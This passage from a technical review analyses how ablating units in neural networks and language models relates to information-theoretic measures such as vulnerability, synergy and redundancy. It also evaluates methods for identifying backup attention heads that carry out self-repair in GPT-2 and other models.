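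### Why the damage can exceed the information lost

The remaining uncertainty is a property of the units, and a real network may predict less well than the units allow. Log-loss measures how well the network actually predicts, as the average of $-\log_2 q$, where $q$ is the probability it assigns to the right answer. The value of $-\log_2 q$ is 0.152 bits when $q$ is 0.9, 1 bit when $q$ is 0.5, and 3.322 bits when $q$ is 0.1.

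For anyone who sees only the units, the lowest achievable log-loss equals the remaining uncertainty. A network reaches it only if its probabilities match the true probabilities of each answer given those units. Any loss above that minimum is decoder mismatch, written $D$. The log-loss is therefore $H(Y \mid \mathbf{X}) + D_{\text{intact}}$ before the ablation and $H(Y \mid \mathbf{X}) + v_j\,I(\mathbf{X};Y) + D_{\text{ablated}}$ after it. Subtracting one from the other gives Gutknecht and colleagues' split of the damage:

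$$\text{rise in log-loss} = \underbrace{v_j\,I(\mathbf{X};Y)}_{\text{information loss}} + \underbrace{D_{\text{ablated}} - D_{\text{intact}}}_{\text{change in decoder mismatch}}.$$

A small example shows how large the second term can be. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ both be exact copies of a fair bit $Y$. The later layer does not use $X_2$ and assigns 90 percent probability to the value of $X_1$.

| Condition | Remaining uncertainty | Log-loss | Decoder mismatch |
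|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| $X_1$ set to 0 | 0 | 1.737 | 1.737 |
| Both set to 0 | 1 | 1.737 | 0.737 |

With $X_1$ set to 0, the network predicts $Y = 0$ with 90 percent confidence on every input. The log-loss is 0.152 bits on the half of the inputs where this prediction is right and 3.322 bits on the other half. The average is 1.737 bits, which is 1.585 bits higher than before the ablation. $X_2$ still determines $Y$, so the information loss is 0 and the whole increase is mismatch. A retrained layer could use $X_2$ instead and avoid the damage entirely.

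The rise exceeds the one bit that the units carried because the network has become confidently wrong instead of uncertain. If it assigned 99 percent probability instead of 90 to the value of $X_1$, the same ablation would raise the log-loss by 3.31 bits, although accuracy would fall by 50 points either way. The replacement value also matters. If the network responds to an $X_1$ of 0.5 by assigning each answer a probability of 50 percent, mean ablation raises the log-loss by only 0.848 bits. The information loss is 0 in all these versions. In larger networks, activations unlike any that the later layers received in training are another source of mismatch between information loss and ablation damage.

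Setting both units to 0 gives the same network output as ablating only $X_1$, so the log-loss again rises by 1.585 bits. But the split changes to 1 bit of information loss and 0.585 bits of mismatch. The split therefore depends on how much information a better decoder could have extracted from the surviving units, even when the network's behaviour is identical.

The four rules that fit the same recordings (AND, OR, $Y = X_1$ and $Y = X_2$) also use two perfect copies. Both units have zero vulnerability under every rule, so the predicted floor is 0 bits, while setting one unit to 0 lowers accuracy by between 0 and 50 points. The floor is correct in all four cases, but it is the same for all of them because it is computed from the recordings they share.

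The change in mismatch can also be negative, because an overconfident network already has some mismatch and an ablation may reduce it. Gutknecht and colleagues therefore guarantee only that the log-loss rises by at least the information loss minus $D_{\text{intact}}$.

For accuracy they derive a weaker floor from Fano's inequality, which links the error rate to the remaining uncertainty. With $M$ possible answers, the error rate $p$ has to be large enough that

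$$h(p) + p\log_2(M-1) \ge H(Y \mid \mathbf{X}_{-j}),$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability $p$. For ten digits, a remaining uncertainty of 1 bit implies an error rate of at least 13.5 percent, but 0.1 bits implies only about 0.9 percent. The floor is least useful when the units are highly redundant, since little uncertainty then remains after any single loss.

### Readable from several units, or robust to the loss of one

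With only two units, information that can be read from either one is the same thing as information that survives the loss of either one. With three or more, the two properties come apart. Gutknecht and colleagues use a different average for each:

$$\bar r = \frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y)}{I(\mathbf{X};Y)}, \qquad \bar v = \sum_j v_j.$$

For a typical piece of information about the target, $\bar r$ is the number of units that each provide it alone, and $\bar v$ is the number of units without which it cannot be read. The table gives both for three units.

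| How three units encode $Y$ | $\bar r$ | $\bar v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Each is a copy of $Y$ | 3 | 0 |
| One is a copy and the others are unrelated | 1 | 1 |
| $Y$ is 1 if an odd number of units are 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Any two determine $Y$, but one alone reveals nothing | 0 | 0 |

The last row uses a method from cryptography for dividing a secret between several people. Let $Y$ and a random number $K$ each be 0, 1 or 2 with equal chance. The three units hold $K$, $K + Y$ and $K + 2Y$, each reduced to its remainder after division by 3. If $K = 1$, for example, the units hold (1, 1, 1) when $Y = 0$, (1, 2, 0) when $Y = 1$ and (1, 0, 2) when $Y = 2$. Because $K$ is random, a single unit is equally likely to hold any of the three values whatever $Y$ is. Subtracting one unit's value from another's removes $K$ and reveals $Y$.

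Observational redundancy is zero here because no single unit carries any information about $Y$. Yet removing any one unit loses none of the information about $Y$, and removing two loses all of it. If several units each carry the same information, it always survives the loss of one of them, but information can also survive such a loss when no single unit carries it.

Gutknecht and colleagues use the Hamming (7,4) code as a practical example. It protects a four-bit message by adding three check bits. Without noise, only one of the seven positions reveals a given message bit on its own, but the check bits allow that position to be reconstructed from the others, so $\bar r = 1$ and $\bar v = 0$. An analyst who examined the positions one at a time would think only this position carried information about the message bit, and would wrongly expect the bit to be unrecoverable without it.

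Averages over a whole layer can also hide differences between units. Suppose the target consists of two independent bits. The exclusive-or of two units gives the first bit, and two other units each copy the second. Both averages then equal 1, the same as if each bit sat in a single unit. Predicting the effect of a particular ablation therefore requires the individual vulnerabilities $v_j$ rather than $\bar v$. These are 0.5 for each of the exclusive-or units and 0 for each copy.

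### When the other units respond

The proof assumes that all other units keep their natural values, which a silent backup does not do. Gutknecht and colleagues do not apply their theorem to backups, so the following calculation extends their work. As before, $X_1 = S$ and $X_2 = S - X_1$, and the output is their sum, but the target is now $S$. In the intact system $X_2$ is always 0, so $X_1$ carries the whole bit and $v_1 = 1$. The theorem's floor is therefore 1 bit.

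Suppose a final step converts an output of +1 or −1 into a prediction made with full certainty, and an output of 0 into even odds. When the experimenter sets $X_1$ to 0, $X_2$ becomes $S$, so the prediction is still right on every input and the log-loss does not rise. If the experimenter also freezes $X_2$ at its intact value of 0, the output is 0 on every input and the log-loss rises by 1 bit. Vulnerability is therefore a lower bound on the rise in log-loss when other units are frozen, but not after an ordinary ablation, when they can respond.

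The calculation can also underestimate the damage. Suppose $X_2$ is a later unit that copies $X_1$. Recordings would be the same as for two independent copies of $S$, so both vulnerabilities are 0. But ablating $X_1$ also changes $X_2$, so the bit is lost.

| What the second unit computes | $v_1$ | Bits lost when $X_1$ is ablated, $X_2$ frozen | Bits lost when $X_1$ is ablated, $X_2$ free |
|---|---|---|---|
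| A separate copy of $S$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A copy of $X_1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The silent backup, $S - X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Vulnerability matches the frozen column in every row. The last column depends on how the second unit would react to an activation that the recordings don't contain.

### Lesions in small digit classifiers

Gutknecht and colleagues tested vulnerability in the digit classifiers mentioned earlier, where the theorem's assumptions hold. Three of the hidden layers had five neurons each. Neurons in the same layer do not receive one another's output, so the others cannot compensate when one is removed, and all information must pass through the layer to reach the output. They trained ten such networks, set each of the 150 neurons to 0 in turn, and measured the drop in accuracy on 60,000 test images. They calculated the vulnerabilities from the training images, which makes the test slightly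 harder.

The table shows the Spearman correlation between each measure and the damage. This statistic compares two rankings and equals 1 if they are identical. The layers are in order of depth.

| Measure | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Size of incoming weights | 0.36 | −0.25 | 0.27 |
| Size of outgoing weights | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
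| Spread of activations | 0.40 | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| Average size of activations | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.29 |
| Taylor saliency | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Vulnerability had a correlation of 0.72 across all three layers together, and it was the only measure with a statistically significant correlation in every layer. Engineers often use Taylor saliency, which multiplies a neuron's activation by the slope of the loss, to choose which neurons to prune, but it did poorly here. The two activation measures were at a disadvantage because most neurons in these networks were close to their maximum or minimum output on almost every image. The comparison leaves out an obvious alternative, the information that a neuron alone carries about the digit.

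A correlation of 0.47 still leaves much of the variation in damage unexplained, and mismatch is a likely reason. The weights after the ablated neuron were fixed, so ablating two neurons with the same vulnerability could do very different amounts of damage. Gutknecht and colleagues measured damage in accuracy rather than log-loss, so their test doesn't show how large the mismatch was.

They also trained networks in which dropout silenced one random neuron of a chosen layer on every pass. This cut the layer's vulnerability to roughly a hundredth of its previous value. Ablating one of its neurons reduced accuracy by less than 0.3 percent on average, compared with 2.8 to 16.9 percent in the ordinary networks. But $\bar r$ rose only moderately, and only in the first of the three layers, so the layers became far more robust without the information becoming readable from many more neurons.

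The lower vulnerability may explain only part of this improvement. Dropout also trains the later layers on inputs in which one neuron is 0, which is what the ablation produces, so it should reduce mismatch too. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

The method probably would not work in much larger layers. Five neurons with eight levels each can form 32,768 patterns, so many of the 60,000 training images have to share one. With hundreds of neurons, nearly every image can have a unique pattern even when one neuron is missing, and an ideal decoder could identify the image from the remaining neurons. Every vulnerability is then close to 0. Gutknecht and colleagues found something similar in a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures of faces and has up to 2,048 units in a layer. In the version with the widest bottleneck, the average vulnerability was zero in all layers, up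 to numerical error.

Continuous activations make the problem worse. Gutknecht and colleagues restricted activations to eight levels because a network with unrestricted activations generally gives every input a distinct pattern, so each layer formally contains all the information in the input. For a language model, the calculation would also have to include the residual stream, which carries information past every head, or heads would look more vulnerable than they are. But including it would probably put nearly every head's vulnerability at 0, which would make the floor useless for predicting which ablations do damage.

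### Ranking neurons by their own information

An older approach ranks each neuron by the information it carries on its own and removes neurons in that order. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) applied it to classifiers trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and small colour photographs. They reduced each neuron's output to on or off and computed its mutual information with the correct class. Then they set more and more neurons to 0, starting with either the most or the least informative.

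When all the neurons of a digit-recognition network were ranked together, removing the least informative first did more damage than removing neurons at random. The difference was small in networks trained with a penalty on large weights and large in networks trained with dropout. Morcos and colleagues had reported a similar pattern earlier the same year and concluded that a neuron's information about the class is a poor guide to its importance.

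Amjad and colleagues then repeated the test within single layers and found that removing the most informative neurons usually did the most damage. They explain the conflict as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group reverses when the groups are combined. First-layer neurons detect general features and individually carry little information about the class, but the second layer depends on them. Second-layer neurons carry more information, but many of them carry the same information. In the networks with dropout, most first-layer neurons ranked below every second-layer neuron, so removing neurons from the bottom of the combined ranking removed almost the entire first layer.

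The positive relationship within layers held in ReLU networks, whose neurons output 0 for any negative input, but it was weak in networks that used an older, S-shaped response or were trained with batch normalization.

Removing the most informative neurons first also showed how much redundancy a layer can contain. In the fourth hidden layer of the photograph classifiers, which had 500 neurons, Amjad and colleagues had to remove roughly the 250 most informative neurons before the network lost its ability to classify. Yet 100 of those neurons were enough for full performance. A neuron's individual mutual information doesn't measure this redundancy. Two identical neurons with high mutual information both rank as important, although, as Amjad and colleagues note, adjusting the outgoing weights always allows one to replace the other. Without that adjustment, the damage from removing one comes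 from decoder mismatch. Individual mutual information instead underrates two neurons that determine the class only through their exclusive-or, since each scores 0.

Vulnerability works better in both cases, with a value of 0 for the identical neurons and 1 for the exclusive-or pair. But it only partly solves the problem of comparing layers. Gutknecht and colleagues could pool their layers because each layer was the only route to the output and $v_j$ is a share of that layer's total. This justification does not apply to a ranking that covers a whole transformer.

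### The synergistic core of language models

The best-known attempt to connect information measures with ablation damage in language models is *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026). It ranks attention heads across the whole network in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, it ranks experts instead of heads. Experts are alternative feed-forward networks within a layer, and the model uses only a few of them for each token.

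To rank the heads, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used the output lengths and pairwise decomposition described earlier, recording the lengths while each model generated 100 tokens in response to each of 60 prompts. For each head, they averaged its redundancy and its synergy over all the pairs it belongs to. They then ranked the heads once by synergy and once by redundancy, and ordered them by the difference between the two ranks. Heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. This pattern was absent at the start of training in Pythia-1B and appeared gradually, so it is not just a by-product of the architecture.

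Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then tested in two ways whether the ranking matters for behaviour. First, they ablated more and more units, either from the most synergistic downwards or in random order, and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from those of the intact model. The synergistic order changed them more in all four models. Second, they added random Gaussian noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads, the most redundant heads, or a random selection, and tested the models on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. They added the noise to the weights that form each chosen head's query and those that write its output to the stream. Accuracy fell most with noise in the synergistic heads, less with noise in random heads, and least with noise in the redundant heads. They give the accuracies only in a chart, and do not state the strength of the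 noise in their description of the method.

They reason that damage to redundant heads should have little effect because redundancy provides robustness. Riedl and Rosas draw the same conclusion, writing that redundant codes "degrade gracefully". In *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) likewise report a catastrophic loss of performance after ablating synergistic components.

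The theory supports the claim about synergy more than the claim about redundancy. If two units carry synergistic information about the answer and no other unit can supply it, no decoder can recover that information after either unit is lost. Redundancy does not guarantee that the damage will be small, as the case of the two copies showed. The redundancy score alone therefore cannot explain a small loss after damage to redundant heads.

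Even for synergy, the strength of the evidence depends on what the scores measure. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues decomposed information about the heads' own later output lengths, not about the answer to a mathematics problem. Their scores are also computed from pairs of heads, and high pairwise synergy doesn't imply vulnerability to ablation. In the example with $K$, $K + Y$ and $K + 2Y$, every pair of units is purely synergistic, but no single unit is needed. Gutknecht and colleagues raise the same objection to earlier work that linked ablation damage to a neuron's average pairwise synergy.

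Depth could also explain the results on MATH. The synergistic heads were concentrated in the middle layers and the redundant ones at both ends, so the experiment also compared middle layers with outer layers. Random heads come from all depths, so their effect would fall between the other two under this explanation as well. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* reports that mathematical reasoning depends on a few critical layers. Removing them cut accuracy in mathematics by as much as 80 percent, while factual recall fell by less. If those layers lie within the synergistic core, any disturbance there would harm performance on MATH, regardless of how synergistic the individual heads are.

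Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues offer a partial answer by citing several pruning studies in which engineers removed middle layers with little loss, so the middle of a network is not always the most sensitive part. They suggest that those studies used tasks that did not require integrating much information. This would explain why mathematics is different, but so would mathematical processing being concentrated in the middle layers. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layer, as Amjad and colleagues did for informative and uninformative neurons.

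Another experiment has the same weakness. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train only half of the heads in a small mathematics model. Its accuracy on MATH improved more when they trained the synergistic half than when they trained the redundant half or a random half. With supervised training, the choice of half made no significant difference. The reinforcement learning result is good evidence that the ranking identifies heads that matter for something, but those heads differ from the others in depth as well as in synergy.

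The size of the disturbance may also have differed between the groups. Suppose a head produces the vector $a$, and the experimenter adds independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each of the weights that write $a$ into a stream of $d$ dimensions. If $N$ is the matrix of added noise, the unwanted addition to the stream is $Na$, and its average squared length is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Na\|^2 = d\,\sigma^2\,\|a\|^2.$$

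A head with an output five times as long therefore disturbs the stream five times as much, even with the same noise in its weights. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues matched their groups by number of parameters, which doesn't equalise this effect. Their ranking depends on how output lengths vary together, not on how large they are, so the synergistic heads may not have longer outputs. The lengths are already in their recordings, so this would be easy to check.

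Noise of this kind isn't an ablation in Gutknecht and colleagues' sense either. A fixed random change to a head's output weights changes the form of the information the head sends to the stream, but leaves most of that information in place. The damage is then largely due to decoder mismatch, which the redundancy between heads does not directly control. Noise in the query weights may remove some information, since it changes which tokens the head attends to.

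The most serious difficulty is that the experiment disturbed many heads at once. Redundancy protects a network only while at least one copy survives, as with the three copies combined by OR. Disturbing a large group of the most redundant heads together is likely to affect many heads along with their copies. This is more likely still because Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found that redundant heads form clusters with strong links inside each cluster. If the heads in a cluster were backing one another up, damaging the whole cluster should have been harmful.

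The small loss could mean that enough copies remained outside the disturbed group, or that those heads contribute little to solving mathematics problems, whether or not they share information. Qin and colleagues guard against a similar confusion by discarding heads with negligible influence before classifying the rest. They report that skipping this step affects both the classification and their method's final performance.

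Ablating the redundant heads one at a time and then in growing groups would distinguish these possibilities. If the heads can substitute for one another, the damage should stay small at first and then rise steeply as the last copies are removed, whereas it should stay small throughout if the heads matter little. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ablated growing groups of heads, but compared only ablation in synergistic order with ablation in random order.

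## Can measurements on the intact model identify the backups?

Predicting self-repair from the intact model can mean predicting whether any repair will follow an ablation, how much of the loss it will restore, or which units will be responsible. These predictions differ greatly in difficulty. Some repair is fairly likely for a head that contributes strongly to the correct token, since many such heads are repaired on average. The amount of repair is sometimes predictable too, as with layer 23 of the Chinchilla model, but in Rushing and Nanda's measurements, the repair of single heads varied too much between tokens to predict usefully.

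Neither prediction identifies the units responsible. In the indirect-object circuit, McDougall and colleagues traced part of the repair to copy suppression rather than to backups, which could not be inferred from the total. Identifying the responsible units matters most to an engineer who wants to remove a behaviour, because the backups may still produce it after the primaries are ablated.

### Two units with identical records

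Gong and colleagues prove that an analyst can't identify a backup from three intact-model measurements recorded for each unit separately: its activation, the derivative of the output with respect to that activation, and the effect of ablating the unit alone. They construct a network in which a backup and an irrelevant unit have the same values for all three.

Let $q$ be 1 when the primaries are present and 0 when they are ablated. The backup's activation $a_b$ and the irrelevant unit's activation $a_n$ are both 1, and ablating either unit sets its activation to 0. The logits are

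$$z = z_{\text{base}} + [\,q + (1-q)\,a_b\,]\,w,$$

where $w$ is a fixed set of logit changes, such as a rise for the right name, and $z_{\text{base}}$ is everything else. The irrelevant unit does not appear in the formula.

| Ablated | $q$ | $a_b$ | Value of the bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Irrelevant unit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Primaries | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Primaries and backup | 0 | 0 | 0 |
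| Primaries and irrelevant unit | 0 | 1 | 1 |

While the primaries are present, the factor $1-q$ is 0, so the backup's activation makes no difference. The derivative with respect to $a_b$ is $(1-q)w$, which is also 0. The backup and the irrelevant unit therefore both have an activation of 1, a derivative of 0 and a single-ablation effect of 0, so any score calculated from these values is the same for both. Once the primaries are gone, ablating the backup removes $w$, while ablating the irrelevant unit changes nothing.

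For values of 0 and 1, the bracket is the OR of $q$ and $a_b$. The backup in this proof is therefore active even before ablation, unlike the silent backup $X_2 = S - X_1$, but it doesn't affect the output then. The same problem arises for the silent backup. If we add a third unit that always outputs 0 to that system and make the output the sum of all three units, the third unit and the silent backup both have an activation of 0, a derivative of 1 and a single-ablation effect of 0, but only the backup responds when $X_1$ is ablated.

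A PID over the activations also fails to identify the backup in Gong and colleagues' construction. The proof uses a single input, so the activations and the output don't vary. Every entropy is therefore 0, and so is the joint information that the four parts add up to. If no part can be negative, all four are 0, whether the primaries are paired with the backup or with the irrelevant unit. More inputs would not help if the two units had the same activation on each of them. Like any information measure, a PID depends only on how often each combination of activations and outputs occurs. Swapping two units with identical activations doesn't change those frequencies, so any such measure would give both units the same score, however many other units it included.

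Real heads never have identical activations, though, and the theorem doesn't cover relations between units. In the construction, the derivative $(1-q)w$ is nonzero when $q$ is below 1. If $q$ can vary continuously, differentiating again with respect to $q$ gives $-w$ for the backup and 0 for the irrelevant unit. An analyst could calculate this in the intact model.

There is some reason to think this would work in GPT-2. When Gong and colleagues scaled the primaries' outputs down by a quarter, the average damage from ablating one documented backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062 logits. Extrapolating linearly predicts 0.107 logits with the primaries fully removed, close to the measured 0.104. So the effect of weakening the primaries slightly predicted the effect of removing them quite well, at least on average. But they did not test a score based on second derivatives.

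### Measuring each head with and without the primaries

The method that they propose instead, conditional co-ablation, measures how much a unit's ablation effect grows when the primaries are removed. Let $P$ be the set of primaries, and let $z_A$ be the logits after ablating the units in a set $A$. The score of unit $u$ is

$$c(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_P - z_{P \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}).$$

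Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a set of logit changes $v$. It is their variance over the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probability $p_i$ for each token, and then averaged over prompts:

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i.$$

Suppose there are only two tokens and the model gives each a probability of 50 percent. If an ablation lowers one logit by 2 and leaves the other alone, the mean drop is 1 and the variance is 1. If it lowers both by 2, the variance is 0, as it should be, because the model's probabilities have not changed.

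In the construction above, the backup's score is $\mathcal{E}(w)$, which is positive, and the irrelevant unit's is 0. Erasers get negative scores. With $S = 1$, ablating the eraser $-0.7X_1$ changes the output by 0.7 while $X_1$ is present, but has no effect once $X_1$ is removed. Using the squared change as the measure of size, its score is $0 - 0.49 = -0.49$. The score can therefore separate a backup from an eraser, which joint ablation and freezing could not do on their own. However, it ignores the direction of an effect, so a head that works against the right answer also gets a high score if its influence grows after the ablation.

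Conditional co-ablation requires the analyst to know the primaries and ablate them, so it is not an intact-model measurement. It takes fewer ablation runs than measuring each head's interaction with each primary. For the three primaries and 141 other heads in GPT-2 small, it takes 283 runs instead of 567.

Gong and colleagues tested how highly the score ranks the eight documented backups of the indirect-object circuit among those 141 heads. They report the result as ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5 on average. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, so it put about 1,001 of the 1,064 pairs in the right order. Single ablation scored 0.603, and the best intact-model attribution score, which estimates ablation effects from gradients, reached 0.665.

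When so few heads are backups, a high ROC-AUC still allows many false positives among the highest-scoring heads. Four of the top eight heads were documented backups, as were about six of the top twenty. A random ranking would put fewer than one backup in the top eight on average.

Most of the improvement came from comparing the two conditions. Ranking heads by their ablation effect after the primaries were removed reached only 0.758, because heads that already mattered in the intact model also ranked highly. Subtracting each head's intact score from its score without the primaries also raised the best gradient method from 0.665 to 0.938. The choice of primaries mattered as much. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues picked the 16 that best matched the real primaries in depth and in how much removing them damaged the task and changed the output. Conditional co-ablation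 with these sets reached only 0.40 on average, so the original result was specific to the name-movers. The result with the real primaries held with other replacement values and with LayerNorm's scaling factors fixed.

### What correlations and attention patterns reveal

A much simpler measurement on the intact model did almost as well. Gong and colleagues recorded the length of every head's output across the prompts, correlated it with the output length of each primary, and averaged the absolute correlations. This co-activation score reached 0.93. The analyst still has to know which heads are the primaries, but doesn't have to ablate them.

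Ranking heads by the share of attention they gave the right name from the end of the sentence did even better, reaching 0.96. That share averaged 19 percent for the documented backups and 3 percent for other heads.

Neither result contradicts the theorem. The theorem concerns a backup that has no effect in the intact model, but the real backups already contributed a little to the answer, so their outputs varied with the prompt. Co-activation also uses a relation between units, which the theorem leaves out.

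A check on the labels provides the best evidence that measurements on the intact model can find heads that carry out repair. Wang and colleagues identified the eight backups by ablating the primary name-movers, which could favour scores computed with the same ablation. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list of heads without removing the primaries. They selected heads that attend to the right name and have weights suited to copying it, and ranked them by their direct contribution to the answer. The top three were the three known primaries. After borderline cases were set aside, five heads that contributed little remained, and three of these were documented backups.

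They then ablated the primaries and froze heads from this list at their intact outputs. The logit difference fell by 0.51, compared with 0.13 when they instead froze heads from the same layers that had similar ablation effects in the intact model. Attention, weights and direct contributions were therefore enough to find heads that take part in repair. But choosing those measurements required knowing that the primaries copy a name, so the approach suits only circuits that researchers already understand.

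### How much of the success is depth?

All eight documented backups are in layers 9 to 11 of GPT-2's twelve layers, which are numbered from 0. The three primaries are there too, which leaves 33 candidates in those layers. Consider a rule that ranks all 33 above every other head and otherwise orders heads at random. Each backup beats the 108 non-backups in earlier layers and, on average, half of the 25 in its own group, so the expected ROC-AUC is

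$$\frac{108 + 12.5}{133} = 0.906.$$

The rule benefits from hindsight, but it shows that a score of 0.93 proves little. Co-activation did favour later layers, with a rank correlation of 0.44 between a head's score and its layer, compared with only 0.11 for conditional co-ablation. Gong and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within layers 9 to 11.

| Score | Requires ablating the primaries | All layers | Layers 9 to 11 |
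|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | No | 0.603 | 0.691 |
| Best gradient score | No | 0.665 | 0.739 |
| Co-activation | No | 0.93 | 0.776 |
| Attention to the right name | No | 0.96 | 0.788 |
| Change in direct contribution | Yes | 0.971 | 0.887 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Yes | 0.941 | 0.909 |

Controlling for depth removes much of co-activation's success, although 0.776 is still well above chance. Single ablation and the gradient score improve, because both tend to favour early layers, which hurt them in the full ranking. Co-activation is now only slightly better than the gradient score. The change in direct contribution does well partly because Wang and colleagues used a similar measurement to find the backups.

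These comparisons depend on very few heads. With eight backups, moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the ROC-AUC by 0.125, about the same as the gap between 0.909 and 0.776.

### Do the chosen heads behave like the backups?

Gong and colleagues also compared the methods by ablating the primaries together with each method's top eight heads. They measured how far the logit difference on each prompt was from its value after ablating the primaries and the eight documented backups. The average gap was 0.99 for conditional co-ablation, 1.79 for co-activation and 1.24 for random sets of eight heads, so ablating the co-activation set matched the effect of ablating the backups less closely than ablating random heads did.

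The co-activation heads may still be important. When Gong and colleagues ablated the primaries and froze each set at its intact outputs, the logit difference fell by 1.97 for the co-activation set, 0.90 for the conditional co-ablation set and 0.57 for the documented backups. By this measure alone, co-activation was the best of the three at finding heads whose response to the ablation matters.

Erasers could explain both results. The eraser $-0.7X_1$ correlates perfectly with the unit it erases, and the co-activation score ignores the sign of a correlation. Freezing an eraser also prevents repair. High co-activation may therefore indicate a duplicate, an eraser or a bystander. The score can't detect the purest kind of backup, a perfectly silent one, because its output is constant and can't correlate with anything.

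Conditional co-ablation also has a modest advantage in the knockout test. Its typical gap of 0.99 is only 0.25 better than the gap for random heads, and it is large compared with the average drop of 1.30 in logit difference when the primaries and documented backups are ablated together.

### Evidence beyond the eight backups

GPT-2's indirect-object circuit is the only one for which Gong and colleagues had a documented list of backups, and even that list is doubtful as a standard. It includes L9H0, whose output can't change when the primaries are ablated because no primary comes before layer 9. That output may matter more without the primaries, but a method that ranked only heads with changing outputs highly would score lower for leaving L9H0 out.

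To test the score without such a list, they applied the freezing test to one head at a time and took the extra loss as the amount that head repaired. They did this for four kinds of primaries, each in three prompt formats, and used different prompts for the scores and the repair measurements. The rank correlation between conditional co-ablation and measured repair was positive in 11 of the 12 cases, but its mean was only 0.123. The mean was about 0.2 for name-movers and for induction heads, and 0.03 for heads that detect repeated tokens.

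The two quantities disagree partly because they measure different things. In the construction used for the theorem, the backup has the same activation before and after the ablation, so freezing it has no effect, yet its conditional score is positive. Most heads also probably carry almost no repair, so much of their order would be due to noise. Even so, with a correlation of 0.123, the score is a poor predictor of how much repair a given head will carry.

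Results from eight other models are less favourable to conditional scores than the GPT-2 results. Gong and colleagues ablated each model's four strongest induction heads along with ten more heads chosen by each method, then divided the damage by that from ablating the same four with ten random heads. Averaged over model families, the ratio was 6.70 for conditional co-ablation and 2.63 for co-activation. The intact-model gradient score, which had reached only 0.665 in GPT-2, averaged 6.86. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, had ratios above 22 for both leading methods and dominates their averages. Conditional co-ablation beat the gradient score in five of the eight models. Any head whose loss does damage raises the ratio, including heads that were important before the primaries were removed. A high ratio therefore shows that a method found heads that matter alongside the primaries, but not that those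 heads are backups.

### Clusters of heads that act together

Researchers can also use co-activation to propose groups of related heads when no primaries are known. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, tested whether such groups matter to the output. For each of 2,000 texts, Xu recorded whether each head's largest attention weight at one position was above or below that head's median. A statistical model then estimated how strongly each pair of heads were associated, given all the others, and a clustering algorithm divided the heads into groups. Xu ablated one group per test and compared the damage with that from ablating five random sets of the same size.

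In two ordinary transformers, OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, the chosen groups passed all four tests, though one only weakly. The clearest result came from ablating a group of ten early heads in OLMo on natural text. This cut the share of correct predictions from 27.8 to 10.4 percent and raised the loss by 1.44 nats, whereas ablating random sets slightly lowered the loss. The two tests on synthetic sequences are weaker evidence because OLMo could hardly do the task even before ablation, getting only 1 percent of those sequences right.

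The fifth test used OLMoE, a model whose layers contain many experts. On natural text, no clear groups appeared until Xu sorted the texts by which experts the model had used. One group had 22 heads, and its structure was stronger than chance would explain. But ablating it improved the model's predictions, lowering the loss by 0.65 nats on the texts where Xu had found the group and by 1.25 nats on the others, several times the improvement from ablating random heads. Xu concludes that clustering can only propose a circuit, and that ablation has to confirm it.

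A group could pass this test even if its heads are not backups for one another. Xu ablated each group as a whole but did not compare the damage with the total damage from ablating each head alone, so the interaction between the heads is unknown. Heads that each add a little, heads that depend on each other in a chain, and heads that replace one another could all pass.

Xu does infer redundancy from one result in Pythia, where ablating a group of nine heads lowered the correct token's logit by 3.00 but raised the loss by only 0.05. Xu takes this to mean that later layers partly reconstructed the lost output. A simpler explanation is that the ablation lowered the competing logits by nearly as much as the correct one, which leaves the probabilities almost unchanged and requires no backup. The loss is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all logits, minus the correct logit, so the first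 term must have fallen by about 2.95. Accuracy did fall from 27.9 to 21.1 percent, so the group mattered, but the logits don't show that anything replaced it.

Attention patterns can also mislead. Xu examined earlier checkpoints of the same models and found that some heads in Pythia already attended strongly to the previous token early in training, although ablating them did no damage. At one early OLMo checkpoint, ablating the heads that would later attend to the first token clearly reduced accuracy, even though they showed no sign of that pattern yet. So although attention patterns picked out GPT-2's name-copying heads, they may not work as well for other circuits.

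Weights can also provide evidence, because a silent backup's dependence on the primary exists in the weights even if it never appears in the activations. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* uses weights alone to divide heads into communities. In GPT-2, it compares ablating five known induction heads, the rest of their community, and the whole community. The damage from the first two ablations did not sum to the damage from the third, and the paper interprets this as redundancy among heads that single-head tests had missed. But a community is a coarse guide to backups. In Pythia-2.8B, the community was so large that 222 of the 443 heads in the matched control group had to come from the community itself.

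### A test that nobody has reported

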